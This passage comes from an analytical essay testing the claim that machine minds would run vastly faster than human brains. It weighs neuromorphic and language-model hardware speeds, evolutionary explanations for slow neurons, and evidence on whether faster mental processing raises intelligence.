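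However, the network had to shrink to fit the hardware. BrainScaleS-1 fills a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across and has about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. A neuron with many inputs needs several circuits joined together, and the wiring cannot provide every connection. Schmidt and colleagues ended up with 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, a tenth of the original network's neurons and less than 1% of its synapses. At 7,712 neurons per wafer, 86 billion neurons would need about 11 million wafers.

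The circuits are also less flexible than software. The designers fixed the type of neuron in advance, and *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) describes how the system has to tolerate faulty components and variation between circuits. The neurons can run through ten seconds of biological activity in a thousandth of a second, but changing the weights or inputs first brings the total to about ten seconds. The speed therefore helps mainly in long experiments.

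Larger analog networks would need fast links between chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, connected chips of the next generation with delays below 1.3 microseconds. For neurons running 1,000 times faster than biology, a 1.3-microsecond delay is equivalent to 1.3 milliseconds, about the time a signal takes to cross a synapse. At 10,000 times, it would be equivalent to 13 milliseconds, so even neighbouring neurons would, if they were on different chips, have a delay equivalent to roughly the time a signal takes to cross a human brain.

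Optical signals might ease that problem. In *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons I*, Shainline, Buckley and colleagues (2018) propose neurons that send each other faint pulses of light and add up the pulses they receive as currents in superconducting loops. These loops have no electrical resistance but work only near absolute zero. The researchers calculate that a 30-centimetre wafer could hold a million such neurons, each firing up to 20 million times per second, which is 20,000 times the highest rate of a biological neuron.

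The evidence for this design comes from tests of single components. In *Demonstration of Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses*, Khan, Primavera and colleagues (2022) built synapses that responded to more than 10 million pulses per second. The group tested each one separately, below 1 kelvin, using an external laser instead of a sending neuron. Each synapse covered at least 0.32 square millimetres, over 300 times the area the group expects from a mature fabrication process.

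### Language models

A language model is a more useful test of the premise in one respect, because it does work that people also do. It produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. To choose a token, the computer passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which needs the previous layer's output. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next, so the computer has to run the layers and produce the tokens one after another.

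In each pass, the computer multiplies those numbers by the model's weights, the connection strengths it learned in training. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and these are the active weights. The processor has to read all of them from memory for every token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. For a model with 49 billion active weights of one byte each, on a device that reads 8 terabytes per second, the time per token is

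49 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (8 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 6 milliseconds,

or about 160 tokens per second.

The arithmetic takes far less time. One multiplication and one addition per weight come to 98 billion operations. Nvidia's B200, which has this bandwidth, can perform about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so it could finish them in about 0.02 milliseconds. When it serves a single user, its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Companies serve many users together because a weight read once can be used to compute a token for each of them. This makes each token much cheaper but doesn't speed up individual answers, and serving large groups slows them down.

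To produce a single answer faster, engineers can split the weights across several devices that read their shares at the same time. Eight devices would cut the reading time to 0.8 milliseconds, but they would have to combine their results within each layer. With 60 layers, two exchanges per layer and 10 microseconds per exchange, communication would add 1.2 milliseconds. The eight devices would then produce about 500 tokens per second, only three times the original speed. Engineers can also have a small model predict the next several tokens and the large model check them in a single pass, so that one read of the weights can yield more than one token.

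Some companies avoid using external memory. Cerebras makes wafer-sized chips that keep the weights next to the processing cores, and OpenAI reported in early 2026 that its GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark model produced more than 1,000 tokens per second on them. The start-up Taalas built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, permanently into a chip's circuits. This chip resembles the hard-wired device that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. It is very fast, but running a different model requires a new chip.

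People speak at about 150 words per minute and read at about 240, or roughly 3.3 and 5.3 tokens per second. The table compares these speeds with output rates in 2026. The last two rows use the companies' own figures.

| System | Tokens per second | Compared with speech | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models on typical services | about 50 to 200 | 15 to 60 times | 9 to 38 times |
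| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | over 1,000 | over 300 times | over 190 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | about 17,000 | 5,100 times | 3,200 times |

These ratios compare words, an imperfect measure of thought. People can often think faster than they talk, and many models generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 160 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take about two minutes.

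Models read much faster than they write because all the tokens of a document are available at the start. The computer can process many of them in parallel and use each weight thousands of times after loading it from memory once. A B200 running at its peak rate would take about 2 seconds to do the arithmetic for a book of 100,000 tokens. Real systems take several times longer, but a person needs about five hours to read the book. When the work is parallel, even ordinary hardware can be thousands of times faster than a person.

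### How much of the advantage survives

| Network | Speed compared with biology or people | Share of a ten-million-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Human-brain scale, 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 times slower | none |
| Microcircuit, four Graphcore chips | 22.7 times faster | 1 part in 440,000 |
| Reduced microcircuit, BrainScaleS-1 | 10,000 times faster | 1 part in 1,000 |
| Superconducting neurons, proposed | 20,000 times faster | 1 part in 500 |
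| Large language models, typical services | 9 to 60 times faster | 1 part in 170,000 to 1.1 million |

The premise therefore holds for small networks and language models, though by a much smaller margin than one would expect from the component speeds. It has not yet held for a simulation of the whole human brain.

The speed of light accounts for part of the loss. At ten million times biological speed, a 0.1-millisecond step would last 10 picoseconds, in which light travels 3 millimetres. Neurons that have to exchange spikes within one step would need to be closer together than that. Long connections allow more room, because a signal that takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain would have a nanosecond to cross the machine, enough for light to travel 30 centimetres. A machine the size of a brain might just be small enough, but today's largest simulations run on machines that fill halls. Light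 in a glass fibre takes about 250 nanoseconds to travel 50 metres, which would limit a machine of that width to about 40,000 times biological speed if it kept the brain's relative timing.

Design and cost account for most of the gap between 40,000 and the speeds engineers have reached. General-purpose chips can run any model but spend most of their time moving data, while BrainScaleS trades size and flexibility for speed. Language models are slower than they could be partly because external memory is cheaper than on-chip memory, and because companies save money by serving many users at once.

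Energy use may prove the hardest of these requirements to reduce. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 nanojoules for each spike delivered to a synapse on Graphcore chips. At the 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ deliveries per second estimated for a human brain, that comes to between 130 kilowatts and 2.6 megawatts at biological speed, compared with about 20 watts for the brain. Running 10,000 times faster at the same energy per delivery would take 1.3 to 26 gigawatts, at least as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Senk and colleagues put the biological figure at 19 to 760 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per delivery, about 17,000 to 690,000 times less than the chips use. Far more efficient signalling is therefore physically possible, at least at the brain's own speed.

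## Evidence from evolution on why neurons are slow

The brain uses thousands of times less energy than a chip to deliver a spike to a synapse, perhaps partly because its neurons are slow. Kurzweil instead attributes their slowness to evolution's inability to start over. If he is right, engineers who start afresh can build faster machines without giving up much, but if slow neurons save energy and space, a faster machine has to give up some of those savings. Each explanation may account for part of the difference in speed between neurons and electronics.

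### The case for lock-in

Natural selection works through small changes, and every animal in a line of descent has to survive long enough to reproduce. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) describe in *The Wisdom of Nature* how this can trap a species at a local optimum, where any small change makes a design worse although some large change would improve it. An engineer can plan the large change and make it all at once, but evolution would need several mutations to occur together, or a series of intermediate forms that each did well enough to survive.

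The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which carries signals from the brain to the muscles of the voice box, is a well-documented case. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a direct route to the gills, passing behind one of the arteries there. As land vertebrates evolved necks, the heart moved down into the chest, and the artery pulled the nerve down with it. In mammals, the nerve on the left side runs into the chest, loops under the aorta and climbs back up to the throat. In a giraffe, this detour is several metres long. At 50 metres per second, four extra metres delay a signal by 80 milliseconds. Slightly shortening the loop would not remove the detour, because the nerve would have to grow on the other side of the artery to take the direct route.

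The nerve shows that evolution can keep a slow route for hundreds of millions of years. It is harder to establish whether evolution has kept a slow kind of signal for the same reason, but the parts that produce the signal are certainly old. A spike depends on ion channels, proteins in the cell membrane that open when the voltage changes and let charged atoms through. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, these channels existed before animals did, and animals later used them in nerves, muscles and glands. Fux, Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *Eukaryotic Voltage-Gated Sodium Channels*, trace the basic structure of animal sodium and calcium channels to a template that yeast, algae and several single-celled organisms share. They also regard fast sodium channels as a limiting factor in the evolution of nervous systems.

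This machinery has a built-in delay because a channel protein has to change shape, and then enough ions have to cross the membrane to change its voltage. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares evolution's position to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. The same article reports that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have circuits with the same basic arrangement for tasks such as vision and navigation, and takes this as a sign that the design has little room for improvement. However, the circuits would also look alike if every lineage had inherited an arrangement that it could not abandon.

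No known animal has replaced its axons with metal wires. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, but Bostrom and Sandberg argue that living things have no way to join them into continuous metal. Cable bacteria, which live in sediment as chains of more than 10,000 cells, come closest to having metal wires. *Long-distance electron transport in multicellular freshwater cable bacteria* describes them as the only known living structures that conduct electrons over centimetres. They use the current to get energy from sulphide in one place and oxygen in another. The fibres that carry the current have a protein core containing nickel and an insulating protein shell, according to *Efficient long-range conduction in cable bacteria through nickel protein wires*.

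*A highly conductive fibre network enables centimetre-scale electron transport* reports biological fibres with a conductivity of up to 79 siemens per centimetre, roughly 12,000 times that of the fluid inside a neuron but only about 1/7,500 that of copper. Biology can therefore make something like an insulated wire, which weakens the claim that no organism could have evolved one. An animal would still have difficulty using these fibres, because they quickly lose conductance in air and a wire by itself does not switch or amplify a signal. Replacing only the axon with a wire might also have brought little benefit, because the delays at synapses and in the cell membrane would remain.

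### Where evolution has made neurons faster

In the human body, some axons that signal dull pain conduct at about 1 metre per second, while those that control large muscles reach about 100. Because the same genes build both, evolution can make neurons much faster than most of those in the brain, at least up to some limit.

One way is to make the axon wider. A spike advances because current from the active stretch of membrane spreads ahead and brings the next stretch to its threshold. The distance over which this current fades is the length constant,

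λ = √(*r*ₘ/*r*ᵢ),

where *r*ₘ is the membrane's resistance to leakage and *r*ᵢ is the resistance of the fluid inside, both for a given length of axon. Doubling the radius halves *r*ₘ but quarters *r*ᵢ, so λ grows by √2, or about 1.4. The speed of a bare axon rises by about the same factor, which is why a fourfold increase in width only doubles it.

The squid's giant axon is an extreme example. It triggers the muscle contraction that jets the animal away from danger. At 20 metres per second, it carries a signal 20 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. A thin bare axon, at 1 metre per second, would take 200 milliseconds, and the delay could decide whether the squid escapes.

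Myelinated axons reach a similar speed in far less space. Each layer of myelin raises *r*ₘ and reduces the charge that the membrane has to store, so current spreads farther and changes the voltage sooner. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that myelin makes conduction about ten times faster in an axon of the same diameter. Myelin-like wrapping evolved separately in vertebrates, some worms and some crustaceans. Some shrimps have giant axons with this wrapping, which conduct signals at about 200 metres per second, faster than any human nerve.

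In some circuits, individual neurons have also become faster. Barn owls locate prey partly by detecting differences of about 10 microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear. Their auditory neurons fire in time with tones up to about 9 kilohertz, although no single cell fires on every cycle. Large synapses drive these cells with strong currents, and special potassium channels end each spike quickly. Some South American knifefish generate an electric field that oscillates about 1,000 times per second, day and night. The neurons that set the rhythm fire once per cycle, and electrical synapses keep them synchronized.

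Neither explanation fully accounts for these animals. Selection has produced faster neurons when a few milliseconds affected survival, so lock-in cannot explain why most neurons in the cortex fire once per second or less. But no known neuron fires 10,000 times per second, and even the shrimp's axons are 50,000 times slower than a long wire on a chip. Lock-in explains this upper limit better than it explains the much lower speeds at which most neurons work.

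### Human and rodent neurons

Human neurons are larger than those of rodents, so signals have farther to travel. Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, tested whether human neurons compensate for the extra distance. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, carry synaptic signals towards the cell body. When the cell fires, a spike also travels back into them. The team recorded from pairs of connected cells in slices of rat brain and in human tissue that surgeons had removed to reach deeper parts of the brain.

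| Measurement | Rat | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path between cell bodies | 260 micrometres | 402 micrometres | 55% longer |
| Delay from one cell to the next | 1.09 milliseconds | 1.10 milliseconds | not significant |
| Spike speed in axons | 0.85 metres per second | 0.85 metres per second | not significant |
| Synaptic signals in dendrites | 0.074 metres per second | 0.093 metres per second | 26% faster |
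| Back-travelling spikes in dendrites | 0.233 metres per second | 0.344 metres per second | 47% faster |

The faster dendrites roughly made up for the longer path, leaving the delay between cells unchanged. Computer models suggested that the main cause of the extra speed was the large set of branches around the base of the human cell. These branches draw current towards the cell body, so the voltage there changes sooner. When the team gave model human cells the basal branches of a rat cell, most of the speed advantage disappeared. Human dendrites were also about 12% thicker, which helped somewhat. They were still faster on average when drugs blocked several kinds of ion channel.

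The delay result comes from only six rat pairs and five human pairs for which the researchers could trace the full path, although a larger set without complete tracing showed the same result. The rats were also young, while the patients' average age was 49. Still, the results suggest that evolution can adjust dendritic speed considerably without replacing the basic machinery. The adjustment kept the delay about the same, as we would expect if a delay of about a millisecond is short enough for these local circuits, or if the disadvantages of a shorter delay would outweigh the benefits.

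Evolution has also been able to tune ion channels substantially, even though their basic design is ancient. In *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling*, Wilbers, Metodieva and colleagues (2023) made human and mouse neurons fire long trains of spikes and measured how the spikes changed shape. After 200 spikes at 70 per second, the voltage in human neurons still rose at 75% of its initial speed, compared with 56% in mice. Human sodium channels opened and shut down more slowly than mouse channels, but they recovered faster, so more of them were ready for the next spike. Giving simulated mouse channels the human pattern of shutting down and recovery made the sodium current as stable as in human cells.

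This tuning probably makes human neurons use more energy. Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, review evidence that human cortical neurons can reach an average maximum of 338 spikes per second, compared with 215 in mice. They also point out that sodium continues to enter human neurons while potassium is already leaving. The two currents partly cancel, and the cell must then spend more energy to restore its ion balance. They also suggest that human membranes may store only about half the usual charge, which would make them faster. This is uncertain, because Oláh and colleagues measured it directly and found no significant difference from rats.

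### The cost of speed in space

Faster axons take up more room, which makes the brain larger and lengthens the distances signals must travel. In myelinated axons, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed requires four times the cross-section. Cochrane and colleagues estimated the net effect by assuming that axons filled most of the brain. They concluded that quadrupling the brain's volume to fit thicker axons would make it only about 25% faster, or 15% after allowing for the extra blood vessels.

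Their calculation needs two corrections. Axons take up closer to half of the brain than the 90% they assumed, and in a larger brain the axons have to be longer as well as thicker. Suppose that half the volume consists of myelinated axons and that the brain's width grows by a factor *x* when their diameter doubles. The other half keeps its original volume, while the axons have four times the cross-section and *x* times the length:

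*x*³ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 4*x*.

The solution is *x* ≈ 1.53. The brain has about 3.6 times the volume, and signals travel 1.53 times as far at twice the speed, so they cross it about 1.3 times as fast. The corrections nearly cancel, and the gain is still small for such a large increase in head size. Scientific American describes the same problem in the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If larger brains kept all these connections and thickened them enough to avoid longer delays, the bundle would push the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

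Wiring also affects the number of serial steps. In Cochrane and colleagues' model, a signal has to reach every one of 10¹⁵ synapses, and each element passes it on to *I* others. This takes log(10¹⁵)/log(*I*) steps of about 2 milliseconds each. More connections mean fewer steps but a bulkier brain:

| Connections per element | Steps | Time at synapses | Width of brain | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
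| 2 | 50 | 100 milliseconds | 1.25 centimetres | 1 millisecond |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 milliseconds | 10 centimetres | 10 milliseconds |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 2 milliseconds | 100 metres | 10 seconds |

The middle row resembles a human brain, where the two delays are about equal. Making synapses instantaneous would only cut the total delay from 20 milliseconds to 10. To make the whole brain ten times faster, evolution would have to speed up synapses and axons and shorten spikes together, and each change would bring less benefit while the others remained slow. Such trade-offs can help create lock-in.

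Cochrane and colleagues also claim that the human brain is within 10 to 20% of its maximum capability. That conclusion deserves much less confidence than the trade-off. They define intelligence largely as the number of memories a system can compare per unit of time, which makes it depend on speed by definition. They also assume a 50-watt brain, when the usual figure is 20 watts, and repeat the myth that people use less than a tenth of their mental capacity.

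Primates evolved a way to limit the distances between neurons that takes fewer resources. In most mammals, neurons grow larger as the brain does, but in primates most of them stay small and closely packed. Scientific American reports that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. The human brain has a similar number (about 86 billion by more recent counts) and weighs 1.4 kilograms.

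### The cost of speed in energy

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Much of that energy goes to signalling. During each spike, sodium enters the cell and potassium leaves, and molecular pumps then use chemical fuel to move both back. A wider axon has more membrane, so it lets in more ions. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use while raising its speed by only about 40%.

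Frequent firing also takes a lot of energy. Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If each calculation were a spike arriving at a synapse, the brain would need between 380 watts and 15 kilowatts, based on Senk and colleagues' figures for the energy used per arriving spike. The brain stays within 20 watts because most of its neurons are not firing most of the time.

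The neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin explain in *Principles of Neural Design* (2015) that neurons should send information at the lowest acceptable rate, because the space and energy required rise faster than the rate. In 2009, János Perge, Sterling and colleagues found support for this in the guinea pig's optic nerve, where the distribution of axon diameters closely matched the distribution of firing rates. The match suggested that firing rate rises in proportion to diameter, while an axon's volume and energy supply rise with the square of its diameter.

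If the energy needed to carry information at rate *r* is proportional to *r*², then *n* axons that share a total rate *R* need energy proportional to

*n* × (*R*/*n*)² = *R*²/*n*.

Ten slow axons would therefore use a tenth of the energy of one fast axon that carried the same information. A brain with a fixed energy supply can do more with many slow cells than with a few fast ones, if the work can run in parallel. The saving is limited because maintaining each cell uses energy even when the cell is silent. Laughlin and colleagues also calculated that axons become extremely unreliable below about 150 to 200 nanometres in diameter. An axon that thin has so few ion channels that a single one opening by accident can set off a spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

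Later measurements suggest that spikes use less energy than physiologists once thought. Early estimates, based on the squid's giant axon, assumed that a spike used about four times the theoretical minimum energy. In 2009, Henrik Alle, Arnd Roth and Jörg Geiger found that axons in the rat hippocampus used only about 1.3 times the minimum. This supports the view that selection has favoured energy efficiency. Fast firing can reduce that efficiency. In 2014, John Lewis and colleagues found that glass knifefish with faster electric discharges used more energy for each spike as well as producing more spikes.

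The evidence that neurons are slow because this saves energy is in one respect stronger than the evidence that evolution was locked into slow components. Researchers can measure how much more energy faster signalling uses in living species, but they cannot rerun evolution to see whether another kind of neuron was possible. However, energy measurements only compare neurons with other neurons. They explain why a brain made of ion channels runs slowly, but they don't show whether a brain made of better materials would also have run slowly.

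### When engineers can improve on evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg offer a test for proposals to improve on an evolved design. They developed it for human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory, but it applies here too. The test asks why evolution has not already produced the improvement. If nobody can give a good reason, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of reason: changed trade-offs, different goals and evolutionary restrictions.

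For most of human history food was hard to get, so a brain that used more energy increased the risk of starvation. Doubling the brain's power to 40 watts would take about 410 extra kilocalories per day, which most people in rich countries could now easily eat. People might therefore be able to feed a faster brain today, although heat, blood supply and head size would still limit it. An electronic mind doesn't need food, and its designers can give it as much power and space as they can pay for.

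Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but people want other things from intelligence. An animal that reacts to a predator a tenth of a second sooner may live longer, but finishing a mathematical proof in an hour instead of a week would have given a hunter-gatherer little advantage. Even if faster proofs had helped people reproduce, evolution may not have had time to respond, because written mathematics is only a few hundred generations old. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) calculates that a mutation which raises reproductive success by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

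Evolutionary restrictions are the answer closest to Kurzweil's argument. According to both versions of the test, evolution probably could not have produced fast silicon chips, even if they would have been useful. Chip factories purify silicon at high temperatures and deposit continuous metal on it, which no cell can do. But Bostrom and Sandberg also require showing that evolution could not have reached the same result by other means. This requirement is not met for moderate gains in speed, since myelin provides some of the benefits of a wire without any metal. It probably is met for a gain of a thousandfold or more, because no known arrangement of ion channels comes close to that.

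The claim that neurons are trapped in a slow design is plausible but uncertain, because nobody has identified the intermediate forms that would have led to a faster design or shown that they would have failed. Bostrom and Sandberg's own example of evolutionary lock-in, the human appendix, is also uncertain. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so they suggest that evolution could not shrink it gradually and never removed it in a single step. In the later version, Bostrom and colleagues say only that this might be so "if this story is correct".

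Electronic speed nonetheless passes the test on all three grounds. This removes one reason for doubt, that evolution would already have found any worthwhile improvement. It does not show that a faster machine would think well, because the test concerns only why evolution did not build one.

### What each explanation implies for electronics

If evolutionary lock-in fully explained why neurons are slow, their slowness would be a defect of the material, and a brain-like machine could be faster just by being made of silicon and metal. The maximum speed of neurons does seem to be limited by their material. Signals in wires and transistors don't depend on proteins changing shape, so electronics can be much faster.

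The economic explanation also applies to electronics, because faster chips use more energy per operation. A transistor needs a higher voltage to switch faster, and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage. If halving the clock rate lets engineers reduce the voltage by 20%, each operation takes 0.8² = 0.64 times as much energy. Two slower circuits can then do the same parallel work as one fast circuit with 36% less energy. Chip designers who have to limit heat therefore benefit from using many slower parts, as the brain does, though their slower parts still switch in less than a nanosecond.

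The brain's 20-watt limit would not apply to an electronic brain. One Nvidia B200 processor draws about 1,000 watts, as much as 50 human brains, and a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much as 5 million. A machine that matched the brain's energy use per operation but ran 10,000 times faster would need 200 kilowatts, which a data centre could easily supply. At the efficiency of the Graphcore chips in the spiking-network trials, the same speed would require gigawatts. The power an electronic brain would need to run fast therefore depends mainly on how far engineers can close the efficiency gap between chips and the brain.

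## Evidence from people on whether faster processing raises intelligence

Some people process information faster than others, so researchers can test the third premise, that speed limits intelligence, without building a faster brain. Faster people score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, but it is much less clear that speed is the reason. The few experiments that have made people faster have had mixed results.

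### What the tests measure

An intelligence test combines tasks such as defining words, completing patterns and repeating digits backwards. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, and psychologists summarise this correlation as a single factor called general intelligence, or *g*. An IQ score estimates *g* on a scale with a population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The score compares a person with other people and, unlike a time or a length, has no absolute unit.

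*Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* (Schmitz, Rotter and Wilhelm, 2018) describes mental speed tasks as so simple that anyone can solve them given enough time. In the Hick task, a common reaction-time test, one, two or four rectangles appear on a screen, and people press a key as soon as a plus sign appears in one of them. They respond more slowly when there are more rectangles.

Inspection time is the shortest exposure at which a person can reliably tell which of two lines flashed on a screen was longer. The test doesn't require a quick response. *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence* reported an average of about 50 milliseconds. Researchers also record brain waves through electrodes on the scalp. One wave, the P3, typically peaks 300 milliseconds or more after someone sees something that needs a decision. Its delay (latency)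 shows roughly how long the brain took to classify what the person saw.

All three measures reflect many neurons working in sequence. At 5 milliseconds per stage, an inspection time of 50 milliseconds is long enough for about ten stages. A person could therefore be quick because each stage is short or because their brain needs fewer stages.

### How closely speed and intelligence are related

A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Response times correlate negatively with intelligence, meaning that people who score higher tend to take less time. In 2008, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies of many speed tasks and found an average correlation of −0.24. For inspection time, *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task* cites a meta-analysis of 92 studies with an average of −0.30,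 or −0.51 after corrections for unreliable measurements and for samples that varied less than the general population. The corrections raise the shared variation from 9% to 26%.

Population samples give similar results. In 2001, Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford tested 900 Scots in their fifties and found that intelligence test scores correlated at −0.31 with simple reaction time and at −0.49 with reaction time when choosing between four keys. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, extended this work to 2,196 people aged about 30, 50 and 69.

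Most intelligence tests have a time limit, so fast people might score higher only because they reach more questions. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, examined this with 200 young adults, who took a reasoning test made of abstract figures, with three or four minutes for each part, and then the Hick task, which measures reaction time. Reaction time and reasoning had a correlation of −0.42. The researchers then used the questions people had not reached to estimate the effect of time pressure and separate it from reasoning ability. The correlation weakened only to −0.32.

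This was a statistical adjustment, since everyone took the timed test. Borter and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies that used untimed tests. In one, with 367 participants, the correlation was weaker without a time limit but did not disappear. The other found no significant difference. So time pressure probably explains only part of the relationship.

Borter and colleagues also divided reaction time into a basic part, which stayed the same in every version of the task, and a part that grew with the number of choices. Average reaction times rose from 263 milliseconds with one rectangle to 402 with four. After the adjustment for time pressure, the basic part barely correlated with reasoning (−0.07), while the part that grew correlated at −0.48.

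This is hard to reconcile with the simplest theory of mental speed, which *Binet's Error* compares to people running the same program on faster or slower processors, because a faster processor should shorten the basic part too. However, that part also reflects finger movements, alertness and motivation, which could hide a modest effect of neural speed.

Lapses of attention may also contribute. Schmitz and colleagues describe many studies in which people's slowest responses predicted their intelligence better than their fastest ones. Occasional lapses would produce a few very slow responses, while a uniformly slow brain would delay the fast ones as well. Not every study has found this pattern, and it seems more common in complex tasks.

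### What a fast decision may reflect

Psychologists often describe a quick choice with the diffusion model. In this model, noisy evidence builds up over time until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person gives the corresponding answer. The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed at which evidence accumulates, *a* is the distance between the thresholds, and *s* measures the noise. If the process starts midway between the thresholds,

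accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−*va*/*s*²)),

mean decision time = (*a*/2*v*) tanh(*va*/2*s*²).

Schmitz and colleagues report that differences in drift rate can account for most of the known links between reaction times and intelligence. But clearer signals can raise the drift rate without faster neurons. With a drift rate of *v* = 1, a boundary separation of *a* = 2 and noise of *s* = 1, a person gets about 12% of decisions wrong. If clearer signals double the drift rate without changing the noise, errors fall to about 2% and decisions take 37% less time. If instead the whole process runs twice as fast, evidence and noise both build up faster, so decisions take half as long but the error rate stays at 12%.

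The second person could still use the extra speed to collect more evidence. If they raised their thresholds until decisions took as long as before, they could cut their errors to about 4%. Speed can therefore improve performance in this model when it is used this way, but we can't tell from a correlation between quick decisions and intelligence whether faster parts or clearer signals caused it.

### Neurons from patients with known IQ scores

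*Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) looked for a connection between intelligence and the properties of individual brain cells. The tissue came from 46 patients who had surgery for epilepsy, tumours or other conditions. To reach diseased areas deeper in the brain, surgeons removed a small block of cortex from the temporal lobe, at the side of the head. This block showed no signs of disease. The patients had taken IQ tests, usually in the week before surgery.

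The team kept slices of the tissue alive, injected current to make the neurons fire, and recorded spikes from 129 neurons in 31 patients. They measured how steeply the voltage rose during each spike, without knowing the patients' IQ scores. They then compared patients who scored above and below 100:

| Measurement | IQ below 100 | IQ above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 21 | 10 |
| Neurons | 91 | 38 |
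| Rise speed at 20 to 40 spikes per second | 268 millivolts per millisecond | 338 millivolts per millisecond |
| Share of the first spike's speed retained | 74% | 84% |

The groups did not differ significantly on the first spike in a series, but they did when the neurons fired repeatedly. Goriounova and colleagues concluded that repeated firing affects neurons less in people with higher scores. However, when they used each patient's exact score, the first spike correlated with IQ (0.41) almost as strongly as spikes at 20 to 40 per second did (0.46). Repeated firing may therefore matter less than the group comparison suggests.

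The higher-scoring group's spikes rose 26% faster, but this saves little time. If a spike rises by about 100 millivolts, the rise takes at least 0.37 milliseconds at the lower speed and 0.30 at the higher one. Across 100 stages in sequence, the difference would save about 8 milliseconds out of half a second.

Goriounova and colleagues also propose that a neuron whose spikes rise steeply can time them more precisely, so its output can follow rapidly changing inputs and carry more information. In simulations of the patients' neurons, those with the longest dendrites could follow signals of up to 400 to 500 hertz, and smaller ones up to about 200.

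Dendrite length makes the result harder to interpret. In 25 patients with complete neuron reconstructions, total dendrite length correlated with IQ at 0.51. Among the 21 neurons with both measurements, those with longer dendrites also slowed down less (a correlation of 0.55). Longer dendrites make spikes rise faster in the simulations, but they also have room for more synapses and can combine more inputs. Higher scores might therefore come from better-connected neurons, with faster spikes as a side effect. Separating the two explanations would require many more neurons, including large ones with slow spikes and small ones with fast spikes.

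The sample is also small. With 31 patients, a correlation of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.70. The average IQ of all 46 patients was about 90, and 41 of them took drugs for epilepsy. Some of these drugs act on sodium channels and can also impair thinking. Goriounova and colleagues found no relation between the patients' disease history and either their neurons or their IQ scores, which is reassuring but not decisive in a group this small.

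Miller and Sherwood (2019) point out in their commentary, *What single neurons can tell us*, that features of single neurons explain only a minority of the variation in IQ. In 2022 Djai Heyer, Natalia Goriounova and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the left temporal cortex but not the right. This result supports the original finding but came from the same laboratory, so a replication by a separate group would be more convincing.

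### Experiments that make people faster

To find out whether faster processing causes higher intelligence test scores, researchers have to change people's processing speed. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) used nicotine patches for this purpose. Neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew who had received nicotine and who had received a placebo. Participants took intelligence tests and did a memory task in which they learned a short list and then decided whether an item shown afterwards was on it.

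Nicotine shortened both reaction times and P3 latencies in the memory task, but it did not significantly change intelligence scores. The researchers concluded that greater speed does not cause greater intelligence. They suggested that structural properties of the brain affect both, so the two could be correlated even if neither causes the other.

The conference abstract *Faster equals smarter* reports a study that tested the same 47 people with nicotine and with a placebo. The differences had *p* values of .026 for reaction time, .010 for P3 latency and .078 for intelligence. A *p* value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and researchers usually treat values below .05 as significant. The intelligence result was close to that threshold, so it is only weak evidence that nicotine had no effect on intelligence.

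A rough power calculation suggests that the experiment was too small to settle the question. If people's scores in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.8, a study of 47 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 4 IQ points. On the same assumption, the reported statistics imply that nicotine made people faster by about 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation between speed and intelligence, taken as 0.3 to 0.5, came from speed causing intelligence, the expected gain would be only 1 to 2 IQ points. The experiment can therefore rule out a large effect of speed but not a gain this small.

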